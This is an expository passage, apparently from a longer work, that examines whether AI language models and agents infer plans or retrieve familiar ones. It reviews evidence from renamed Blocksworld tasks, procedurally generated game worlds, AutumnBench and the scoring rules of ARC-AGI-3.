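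A correct answer of "impossible" isn't conclusive either, because an agent could give that answer whenever a task contains an unusual rule. Each unsolvable task therefore needs a solvable version that differs in one fact, such as a limit of two blocks per stack instead of one. The instructions also need to allow "impossible" as an answer, because asking for a plan suggests that one exists.

Impossible tasks can affect how people approach the tasks that follow. Shulman describes an experiment in which the psychologist Richard Christie frustrated participants with an unsolvable task. They were then more likely to try the practiced water-jar formula on the problem where it fails. An experimenter who mixes solvable and unsolvable tasks should vary their order, or this after-effect could look like a lack of ability.

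### Why an error doesn't show an inability

An error is good evidence of retrieval when it would have been the right answer in the familiar case. Suppose an agent working from the facts would recommend walking to the car wash 5 percent of the time, perhaps because it misread the question. An agent with a policy of walking short distances would recommend it 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for "walk" is then 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06, which is strong evidence that the agent didn't infer its answer on this occasion.

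These failures don't settle whether the agent *could* have inferred the answer. An agent that couldn't should keep failing when the experimenter changes things unrelated to the logic of the task, and in several of these studies it didn't. Students who failed problem 8 after 40 practice problems would very probably have solved it after none. Shulman also reports that people stick to the formula more under time pressure and less when they have longer to reflect.

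The evidence from language models is similar. GPT-5 chose driving in seven of its ten runs, and when it was right it explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Such an explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, but it shows that the relevant fact was available to it. In Li and colleagues' first benchmark, a slight hint, such as emphasizing the words "my car", raised the models' pass rate from 59 to 75 percent. They also cite an experiment by Heejin Jo in which a more structured prompt raised one model's accuracy on the car wash question from 30 to 85 percent.

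Hints need care because a strong one supplies part of the inference being tested. A prompt that states that the car must be at the car wash tests only whether the model can use a precondition, while the original question also tests whether it can find one. One of Li and colleagues' variants asks how to get the car to the car wash, which leaves almost nothing to infer. Success on such questions shows only that a model can carry out the last step of the inference.

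Shulman's own experiment with rats shows the distinction in a simpler setting. Ten hungry rats learned to run to food along a short, direct path. Shulman then put them in a harness and made them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. When they were free to choose afterward, they took the long path significantly more often than before. Someone who saw only these last runs might conclude that the rats couldn't find the short path.

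To make a case for inability, an experimenter would have to show that an agent can't find another method even when it knows every fact the task requires, has enough time, and has learned that the usual method fails. We don't know whether the 33 models that chose walking in all ten of Opper's repeat runs meet that standard, because Opper asked them all the same question in the same words and never told them that their answer was wrong.

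## Blocksworld with the names changed

Obfuscation changes only the words used to describe a task and keeps every fact the same. An experimenter replaces "pick up" with, say, "attack" or a string of random characters, and renames every other action and fact in the same way. The old plan still works once the agent translates it into the new names. In the river-crossing puzzle, by contrast, giving the farmer a bigger boat changes the facts, so the familiar plan is no longer the right one.

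A classical planner does equally well whether or not the names are changed, because it uses only the stated preconditions and effects. An agent that infers its plan from stated rules should also be largely unaffected by the change, while an agent that recalls plans by their familiar wording no longer has that wording to go on. Planning researchers first used this test on their own programs. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues recount in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that Drew McDermott brought disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check whether the competing planners were truly general.

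### One action under three sets of names

Blocksworld is the standard name for stacking tasks like the one with blocks A, B and C. The version in these tests splits each move into two actions. A hand picks up a block from the table or unstacks it from another block, then puts it down on the table or stacks it on another block. The table shows the rule for picking up a block X, using names that Goh, Kos and Goel (2026) list in *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks*. Each random string has 16 characters, but the table shows only the first four.

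| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up X | Attack X | 1jpk X |
| Must be true before | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | Province X, planet X, harmony | aqcj X, 51nb X, 3cov |
| Becomes true | The hand holds X | Pain X | gk5a X |
| Becomes false | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | Province X, planet X, harmony | aqcj X, 51nb X, 3cov |

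Suppose B sits on C and the goal is to have C on B. In ordinary words, the plan is to unstack B from C, put B down, pick up C and stack it on B. With the misleading names, the goal is that C "craves" B, and the agent has to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B.

### Approximate retrieval

In 2023, Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their co-authors gave language models 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. Each prompt explained the rules in English and included one solved example. GPT-4 solved 206 tasks with ordinary names, 26 with misleading names and 12 with random ones. Without the example, it solved 210, 1 and 0 respectively.

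The researchers also gave 50 people one task each, picked at random from the same 600. Thirty-nine produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. All 50 saw the ordinary names, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with names like "attack" and "planet".

Kambhampati's explanation is that models like GPT-4 do "approximate retrieval". Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, contrast this with the slower, deliberate reasoning that they think planning requires. A model doing approximate retrieval produces something that resembles the plans that accompanied similar text in its training, rather than looking up a stored plan word for word. In the terms used for the stacking task, this is plan retrieval with blending. The 2023 paper likens it to case-based planning, an older AI technique in which a program recalls the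 plan for a similar case and adapts it.

In one of the 2023 experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans, right or wrong, to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs its flaws. With ordinary names, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from nothing, so the recalled plans were useful drafts even though they were often wrong. With misleading names, LPG needed 16.1 steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, so the drafts didn't help.

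GPT-4 might have been able to plan but unable to see what the new names meant. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues added a full translation to the prompt, explaining, for example, that "harmony" means the hand is empty. GPT-4 was good at translating and could solve about a third of the ordinary tasks, so it should have recovered most of its lost score, but it reached only 10 percent. Although GPT-4 had to translate, plan and translate back in a single answer, this result is still the best evidence in these early studies that it depended on familiar wording.

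### From o1 to GPT-5

The same 2024 paper tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. The paper described o1-preview as a model that, unlike earlier ones, seemed to have been built as an "approximate reasoner". The tasks come from PlanBench, a public set of planning tests that Kambhampati's group first released in 2022. Goh and colleagues later reported results for the full o1 and GPT-5 on the same kinds of task.

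| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one solved example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 74.3% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 98.1% | 92.5% |

For o1-preview, these percentages correspond to 587, 317 and 224 tasks out of 600. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 24 percent of 110 Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 tasks impossible, and the model recognized 27 percent of them as impossible with ordinary names and 16 percent with random names. With random names, it also called 11.5 percent of solvable tasks impossible.

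GPT-5 had nearly closed the gap, so PlanBench's small tasks no longer separate the strongest models. The result for o1 is more puzzling. When Goh and colleagues rewrote the rules in a nested, code-like format that lists each goal, the method for reaching it and the facts the method depends on, o1 solved 97.3 percent of the tasks with random names, up from 31.5 percent.

Some of that gain may have other causes. Goh and colleagues also changed the program that extracts plans from the model's answers, so that stray words and symbols no longer made a plan count as wrong. The new format also links each method to a goal, so the agent has slightly less to work out. But the rise is so large that the original 31.5 percent probably reflects the layout of the prompt as much as o1's ability to plan.

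### 360 new tasks in eight domains

PlanBench's tasks are small and have been public for years, which weakens it as a test of inference. Corrêa and colleagues addressed both problems in a study first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Besides stacking blocks, the domains include running an elevator, making sandwiches for children with allergies, painting floor tiles and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.

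Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the formal rules, the task, a checklist of common mistakes, and worked examples from two other domains. A program called VAL then checked every plan, and a plan counted as correct only if each action was possible when its turn came and the last one left the goal satisfied. For the renamed versions, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

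| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | None |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

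Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than all three with ordinary names. With random names, it still solved more than DecStar and only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu.

GPT-4.1 scored as we would expect of an agent that depends on familiar wording, although it solved only 20 tasks before the names were changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks written in random strings, which such an agent could not have done. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this rules out the simplest version of approximate retrieval, in which the model recalls a plan from the wording alone.

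### The domains Gemini recognized

Corrêa and colleagues also saw in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning that the model often identified a disguised domain from its rules alone. For example, it could tell that a task about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban, even though every name was a random string. It consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four.

| Domain | Recognized? | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
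|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | Yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | No | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | No | 45 | 44 | −1 |

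With the new names, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognized and seven fewer in the others, which is 7 percent and 5 percent of its ordinary score in each group. If it had coped mainly by working out which famous puzzle it was facing, it should have done much worse in the domains it never identified. The results therefore support Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that its ability is "not reducible to domain recall".

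The Floortile results support the same conclusion. Gemini identified the puzzle but still lost 7 of 25 tasks with random names, so the names must have made something harder besides identifying the domain.

The comparison is rough, however. The changes are differences between totals, so a loss of one task could mean that the model lost five and gained four. With one attempt per task, chance can move a score by several tasks, and may explain why Gemini did better on renamed Transport tasks. The domains also differ in difficulty. In Spanner, where Gemini solved nearly everything, LAMA never needed more than 21 steps, and both Spanner and Childsnack mostly involve repeating the same actions.

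Gemini may also have drawn on experience without naming it. In Miconic, an elevator picks up passengers and drops them off. The worked examples in the prompt came from Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, and Logistics, where trucks and airplanes carry packages. A model that had learned to carry things from one place to another in any of these domains could reuse the pattern for the elevator without writing "this is Miconic".

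### Failing without relying on retrieval

A model can fail a renamed task for reasons unrelated to planning. Valmeekam and colleagues could get no results from Gemini 1.5 Pro with misleading names, because a safety filter blocked its answers as potentially dangerous. The prompt's many references to attacks and pain had apparently triggered the filter.

Misleading words may also interfere with a plan that the agent is working out. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave 300 four-block puzzles to QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, under 15 sets of names. It solved 96 percent with ordinary names and between 5 and 47 percent with the others. The hardest sets were those whose words already belonged together, such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest", while incoherent mixtures were easier. If the model had failed only because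 it lacked its usual cue, the new sets should have been about equally hard, since they all remove the ordinary words.

Experiments on the model's internals support this explanation. When Kharlapenko and colleagues added random noise to QwQ's early processing of the renamed words, its accuracy rose a little, perhaps because the noise weakened the words' usual meanings. As QwQ reasoned, its internal encodings of the same action under different names also grew more alike. It seems to have gradually learned what each word meant in the puzzle, which an agent has to do before it can plan from the rules.

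Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, changed the names gradually. They gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, with more of the names replaced by meaningless ones each time:

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

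The tasks had the same solutions, so only the names can account for the overall decline. But some failures were malformed actions, and others were actions whose preconditions didn't hold. A malformed action may be just a copying mistake, such as a misspelled name. Debnath and colleagues do not count the two kinds separately. Separate counts would have helped to show whether the model was planning badly or making mistakes when it wrote the plan out.

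Small mistakes like these matter more in long plans. Suppose unfamiliar names make an agent get one action in a hundred wrong, and it never notices. An 8-step plan would be correct 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent, of the time, but a 100-step plan only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. GPT-5's results fit this. Random names lowered its score only a little in PlanBench, where no task needs more than 16 steps, but in Corrêa's much larger Blocksworld tasks its score fell from 21 to 12. An agent that inferred every plan would show the same decline if it made mistakes at this rate.

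Translation seems to help newer models more than it helped GPT-4. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (November 2026), Obadinma and Zhu reported that the choice of new names greatly affected how well DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini planned. DeepSeek-R1 still solved most tasks in a simple world with a key and a locked door when the names were random English words, but only a few when the names were chosen to confuse it. Yet when they asked it what the confusing names meant, it usually worked them out and then planned well from its own translation.

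Obadinma and Zhu suggest that the model struggles to interpret the names and plan at the same time. That is plausible, and if so, its failures would be weak evidence about whether it can infer a plan. But translating the task also restores the familiar words, which an agent that retrieves plans by their wording would need. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have the model translate the task into a second set of unfamiliar but harmless names. If the model succeeded with those names too, familiar wording could not be the reason.

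### Succeeding without inference

A model may also pass because its training data included the disguised puzzles. PlanBench's misleading names have been public for years, and Valmeekam and colleagues added the random names partly because they worried that training data already included the misleading ones. Random names don't completely remove the problem. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ a version with random strings, it identified the task as Blocksworld, mapped the strings onto the usual actions and used far less reasoning than with the other disguises. They took this as a sign that its training data had included some version of the disguised puzzles.

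Corrêa's new tasks protect against remembered answers, since nobody had published plans for them, but a model could still solve them with a remembered method. The domains are well known, and a model can apply the unstack-and-rebuild rule to any new Blocksworld task, whatever the blocks and actions are called.

Retrieval doesn't need names if it matches tasks by their structure. A program could strip the names from every task it had solved, store the remaining structure with the plan, and search the store for a match to each new task. Renaming would have no effect on such a program. PlanBench's tasks have so few blocks that the store could be quite small.

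In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) built a more flexible system, a neural network that chooses each action without search. The network never receives the names, and it represents each action and fact by its role, such as which actions require a fact and which ones make it true. It therefore represents picking up a ball and dropping it elsewhere in much the same way as an elevator taking on a passenger and letting the passenger off.

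The network learned by imitating a planner's solutions to small tasks. When Blocksworld was among its training domains, it solved about 75 percent of larger Blocksworld tasks. By design, changing the names would not affect its score, so it passes the obfuscation test even though it is only a policy.

The network even has some success in domains it was not trained on. Mangannavar and colleagues trained it on seven of eight domains and tested it on the eighth, leaving out each domain in turn. On average it solved 22.6 percent of the tasks in the left-out domain, compared with 3.3 percent for choosing possible actions at random. Its success rate ranged from 68 percent in a domain about visiting every square of a grid to 4 percent in Logistics.

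Besides remembered patterns, however, the network uses the results of a simple means-end analysis. Before it chooses an action, another part of the system works out from the rules which actions produce what other actions need, and how many such links separate each action from the goal. A version without this information and some related features solved only 0.6 percent of the tasks in unfamiliar domains. So the skill that carried over to new domains was largely a habit of using means-end relations that the other part of the system had already worked out.

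Success under new names is therefore strong evidence against retrieval by wording but almost none against retrieval by structure. To rule out both, an experimenter has to change the structure too, for instance by renaming Blocksworld and letting the table hold only three blocks. An agent that recognized Blocksworld despite the new names and started putting every block on the table would then run out of room.

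## Worlds built by a generator

An agent that has already seen a change to Blocksworld, such as limited table space, may be prepared for it next time. Procedural generation addresses this by using a program to draw new layouts, objects or rules at random for every test. The task does not exist until the program runs, so nobody can have published its solution.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed testing general intelligence on games sampled from a formal game-description language. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet suggested testing programs that play video games on a familiar game with new characters or, as a stronger test, on games their developers have never seen. Both tests involve something new, but a player can carry over far more from earlier play when the game is familiar.

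### Four grades of novelty

A small grid game shows the difference. A courier has ten moves to collect a parcel and take it to a house, and each move is one square up, down, left or right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Empty | Empty | Parcel |
| Bottom | House | Courier | Empty |

A generator could change this game in four ways:

- New layout. The courier, the parcel and the house start in different squares.
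- New parameters. A number in the rules changes. The courier now has only five moves, the fewest in which the delivery is possible.
- New combination of known rules. In some training games the house is locked, and stepping on a button opens it. In others the parcel is ice cream, which melts a few moves after the courier picks it up. The test game has both, so the courier should step on the button first, although the order never mattered before.
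- New rules. Each square now collapses when the courier leaves it.

The collapsing floor makes planning necessary even on this tiny board. The courier can reach the parcel by going up and then right, or right and then up, and under the old rules both routes are equally good. Under the new rule, going up first destroys the top middle square, which leaves the courier with only the bottom right square to step on and no way to the house. Going right first leaves the top row intact for the way back. An agent that took any shortest route to the parcel would fail about half the time. An agent that noticed the new precondition, that the next square must still be there, could compare the two routes and choose the one that works.

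The grades describe how far a task is from the agent's experience, not how hard it is. A huge maze under the old rules may be harder than this board with a collapsing floor. The grades also depend on the agent. Collapsing floors are common in video games, so a language model has probably read about them.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose a measure of whether two sets of rules, E and E′, really differ for an agent:

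d(E, E′) = sup over π of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

Here *z* is the record of what an agent observes, does and receives over a fixed number of steps. Each π is one of a chosen set of probing agents, *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and "sup" means roughly the largest value any of the probing agents produces. If *d* is zero, none of them could tell the two worlds apart. For example, if the collapsed squares look normal until someone tries to step on them, probing agents that never retrace their steps would find no difference between the old floor and the new one.

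A value above zero is not enough for a test of planning, though, because painting the floor green would also produce one without requiring any plan to change. The experimenter should therefore also run the best old policy in the new world and check that it fails.

### Millions of layouts, one policy

On a 20-by-20 grid without walls, the courier, the parcel and the house can start in 400 × 399 × 398 arrangements, or about 63.5 million. One short policy solves them all: walk towards the parcel until you have it, then towards the house. A learner could pick up this policy from a few thousand random layouts and then solve a million new ones without working out a plan for any of them. A more complicated generator needs a larger policy, but with enough training a learner may be able to store that too.

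An experiment with trained agents shows how much the grade of novelty can matter. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) uses a game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which the player fetches a message from one character and takes it to another while avoiding an enemy. A short manual describes each character's movement and role. The agent learns to predict how the game unfolds and uses these predictions to practice during training, but when it plays, it follows a policy and does not look ahead.

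In every training game, one character chased the player, one fled and one stood still. The agent won 96.6 percent of new games that kept this combination of movements, even though the manuals used new wording and the characters had new roles. It won only 51.6 percent of games with combinations it hadn't seen in training, such as three chasers.

We would expect that drop from a policy fitted to one combination, but not every policy fails this way. Nguyen and Lee also quote results for EMMA, an earlier agent that doesn't look ahead either. After practicing on easier versions of the game, EMMA won 95 percent of the games with unseen combinations. An agent that succeeds on new combinations of known rules may therefore still be following a policy.

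### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, compared how well a language model plans on new tasks under familiar rules and on tasks under new rules. Their generator produced random tasks in ten planning domains, including Blocksworld, and a classical planner solved each one. After removing duplicates, they had 40,000 solved tasks, 4,000 per domain, and used most of them to train Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. They then tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same domains and on 500 from two domains left out of the training, Rover and Briefcase.

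| Test tasks | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| Ten trained domains | 82.9% |
| Rover | 0% |
| Briefcase | 0% |

If tested only on fresh tasks, this model would have looked like a fairly good planner on average, though its scores in the trained domains ranged from 100 percent in tile painting to 16 percent in a satellite domain.

The failed plans are more informative than the scores of zero. In the new domains, the model wrote its plans in the correct format and rarely broke a precondition, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It could mostly tell which actions were possible, but it did not choose actions for what they would contribute to the goal, and choosing them that way is the central part of means-end inference.

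The model followed the preconditions, but even this is weak evidence that it had understood the new rules. A rover can drive back and forth between two places without breaking any precondition, as long as the model keeps track of the rover's location. The model may also have reused a pattern from its training domains, as Gemini may have done with the elevator tasks.

Belcamino and colleagues also trained three variants of the model. In one, random symbols replaced the names, with a different set for each task. The average in the trained domains fell to 71.4 percent, but the effect varied greatly: the score in a maintenance domain went from 98 percent to 0, while Blocksworld rose from 90 to 100. Another variant learned from plans without time stamps and brackets, which say nothing about what to do next. Its Blocksworld score was only 4 percent. (Some of this may be instability, since the original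 model's Blocksworld score also jumped about during training, from 96 percent to 50 and back to 90.)

Training rewarded the last variant for plans that a checking program accepted, whether or not they matched the planner's solutions. It averaged 78.1 percent in the trained domains, but all three variants scored zero in the new ones. The reward scheme also gave a little credit for legal plans that missed the goal, which might have encouraged wandering, but the original model wandered too.

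Belcamino and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence about their own setting but not about language models in general. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and before any training it planned too poorly to earn enough rewards to learn from. Much larger models do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved about a third of Corrêa and colleagues' Rovers tasks.

### Generating whole games

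A generator can also produce the rules. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's model o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and the code to run them. They discarded games that crashed or went on too long, and trained game-playing programs on the rest. They kept 126 games in which one version of the program beat another more than 80 percent of the time, which showed that skill mattered. Language models then played each game 30 times against the weaker version. Even the weaker version simulated 100 continuations before every move.

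At each turn, the models received the rules, the position and a list of legal moves, so they had to plan but did not have to discover anything. GPT-4o won 8.9 percent of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5 percent. Models trained to reason before answering won much more often, with o3-mini at 31.1 percent, DeepSeek-R1 at 32.5 percent and o1 at 36.3 percent. All of these models are now old. GPT-4o lost mostly through ordinary defeats rather than illegal moves, but this is weak evidence of how well it understood the rules, because it could pick from the list.

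A game with newly written rules can still be won with an old plan. In one of the games, Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other side. This works because whenever the opponent has a legal move, its mirror image is legal too. A model could derive this strategy from the rules, but it could also recall it, since mirroring wins many older games.

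The model that writes the games also matters. When GPT-4o wrote 1,000 games, only 10 survived the same filters, and 8 of those were almost identical to tic-tac-toe. Verma and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to compare the code of the o1 games and found only moderate overlap, but two games can share little code and still have similar winning strategies.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, had an ordinary program make the random choices instead. The program assembles card-betting games from parts such as decks, auctions, betting rounds, chances to peek at the opponent's cards and side bets. It generated 12,351 games, and 2,000 passed checks that they were playable, reasonably short and not too favorable to one player. From these, the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible, gave 12 models the rulebook for each game, and had them play more than 40,000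 matches.

GPT-6 Astra did best. We would expect it to finish about 0.7 chips per game ahead of an average model from the group, and Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest, to finish about 2.6 behind. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of the games where the best action depended least on what happened later, and 5.0 in the third where it depended most. That is what we would expect if the stronger models looked further ahead, although games with larger payoffs may account for some of the difference.

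These games are mostly new combinations of known rules. Shadarevian and colleagues state that a new game rules out a memorized solution but not the transfer of general strategic knowledge, which is what they set out to measure. By their measure, a model that has learned when to bluff and applies this to an unfamiliar deck has succeeded, but its success doesn't show whether it inferred the plan or retrieved it.

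### Learning the rules and using them

When a game doesn't state its rules, an agent can fail because it never discovered them or because it couldn't plan with them. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tried to separate these with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. People wrote these worlds as short programs, so they are not random draws, and they range from growing plants to versions of the strategy game Nim. The agent first explores a world freely, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. It then has to do one of three things:

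- predict a hidden part of the grid after a series of actions, choosing from six options;
- notice when one of the rules changes;
- bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Only the last task requires a plan. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models tested, scored 39.9 percent overall, with 44.2 percent for prediction, 19.8 for noticing changes and 55.8 for planning. Companies have since released stronger models. At first sight, these scores suggest that the model planned better than it understood the worlds. But Warrier and colleagues also ran an agent that pressed keys and clicked squares at random, and within 1,000 steps it reached the planning goal 39.9 percent of the time on average. In nine worlds it always succeeded. Guessing among six options is right only 16.7 percent of the time, so the two tasks have very different starting points:

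| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 44.2% | 16.7% | 33% |
| Planning | 55.8% | 39.9% | 26% |

After this correction, the model no longer does better at planning than at the other task. The comparison is rough, because the model may have used far fewer than 1,000 steps.

Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues based the human score of 90.2 percent on the 80th percentile of their results, to represent an engaged participant. A planning problem that only 5 of the 20 people solved would therefore count as fully solved. The models had a single attempt at each problem. People are probably better at these tasks than the models were, but by less than the difference between 90 and 40 percent suggests.

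Another program did worse than the human score even though it had the true rules of every world and searched for a plan. It searched only ten actions deep, so it would have missed any longer plan.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a contrasting case, in which several abilities are hard to separate. A language model built 100 simplified versions of popular video games, which people helped to refine, and 106 participants had two minutes with each game they played. The best of seven models reached 8.5 percent of the typical human score. The models did worst in games that raters considered demanding in memory, planning or learning how the world works. But a low score could come from difficulty with any of these, since one game can demand all three, or from having to read screenshots and choose actions a second at a time.

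### Designing the test

To test for more than a stored policy, an experimenter should hold out rules and not just levels. The number of rule sets then matters more than the number of tasks. Belcamino and colleagues' 500 unseen tasks came from only two domains, so they are closer to two observations than to 500. *AutoEnv* (2025) describes a generator that produced 358 levels across 36 environments for about four dollars per environment on average, so testing on dozens of rule sets need not be expensive. Showing that the rule sets really differ is harder. In their survey of such environments, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have paid much less attention to measuring diversity.

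A failure is evidence against planning only if the agent knew the rules. If a plan depends on four rules and the agent has learned each one independently with probability 0.9, even a perfect planner would know all four only 66 percent of the time. Giving the agent a rulebook helps, but the agent may still misread it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a direct check, in which models receive a game's formal rules and must work out the state that follows a move.

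The check should cover the rules the plan needs and preferably come from the same run. Each AutumnBench task begins with its own period of exploration, so a correct prediction in one run doesn't show that the model knew the rules when it planned in another. In the courier example, one could ask the agent after its attempt what happens to a square when someone leaves it. If the agent answers correctly but went up first, it knew the rule and did not use it.

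Finally, the experimenter needs to know how well an agent can do without planning. On the board with the collapsing floor, an agent that chooses at random between the two shortest routes to the parcel and then takes any open path to the house will succeed half the time, so a score of 55 percent on many such boards would be very little evidence of planning. A stricter baseline is a policy trained on thousands of draws from the same generator and tested on the held-out rules without any search. If that policy does as well as the agent under test, the new rules were not new enough to require inference.

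## ARC-AGI-3 and games with unstated rules

A player in AutumnBench has to discover the rules but eventually receives a goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, players receive neither the rules nor a goal. It consists of 135 small, handmade video games without instructions. François Chollet, who proposed tests of this kind in 2019, designed it.

In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

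The games are meant to have new rules, not just new layouts, but they draw on a few ideas that the designers expect everyone to have: objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures such as keys. A picture of a key could trigger the kind of habit that led GPT-OSS-20B to collect a key when there was no door to open.

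The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included only games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. But people finished the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players finished one game, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

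### Counting actions

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level, *h* is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and *a* is the number the agent took. The level score is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that matches the median scores 1, and an agent that needs twice as many actions scores 0.25. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the median, when the level would be worth only 0.04. (As written, the formula allows a score of up to 1.32, although ARC Prize's documentation gives the maximum as 1.15.)

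Later levels count for more. The score for a game is an average in which each level's weight is its number, as in this invented game with five levels:

| Level | Median person | Agent | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 actions | 10 actions | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 out of 15, so the agent gets 37 percent for the game, even though it finished four of the five levels. Those four levels could have earned it at most 10/15, or 67 percent, however efficiently it played them. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

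The foundation changed the formula on 14 April 2026, about three weeks after the launch. Originally *h* came from the second-best player, and the cap was 1 instead of 1.15. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest route out of reach, so one lucky player could set a standard that others could not meet. Under the old cap, someone who easily beat the standard on all but one level would still finish below 100 percent. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they don't explain the much larger rise that followed.

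ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning or tool calls as actions, so the score measures how much experience of a game an agent needs, not how much it computes. An agent will need few actions if it infers the rules quickly, or if it has played a similar game before and has little left to discover.

### Practice on millions of similar puzzles

The foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), consisted of static puzzles. Each puzzle showed a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver had to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles differed from one another, and the foundation kept its official test puzzles private, so a model couldn't simply memorize the answers.

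*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this protection failed once models could produce their own practice material. A company could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, nearly every private puzzle would resemble one the model had practiced. The courier game on a 20-by-20 grid is a test with the same weakness.

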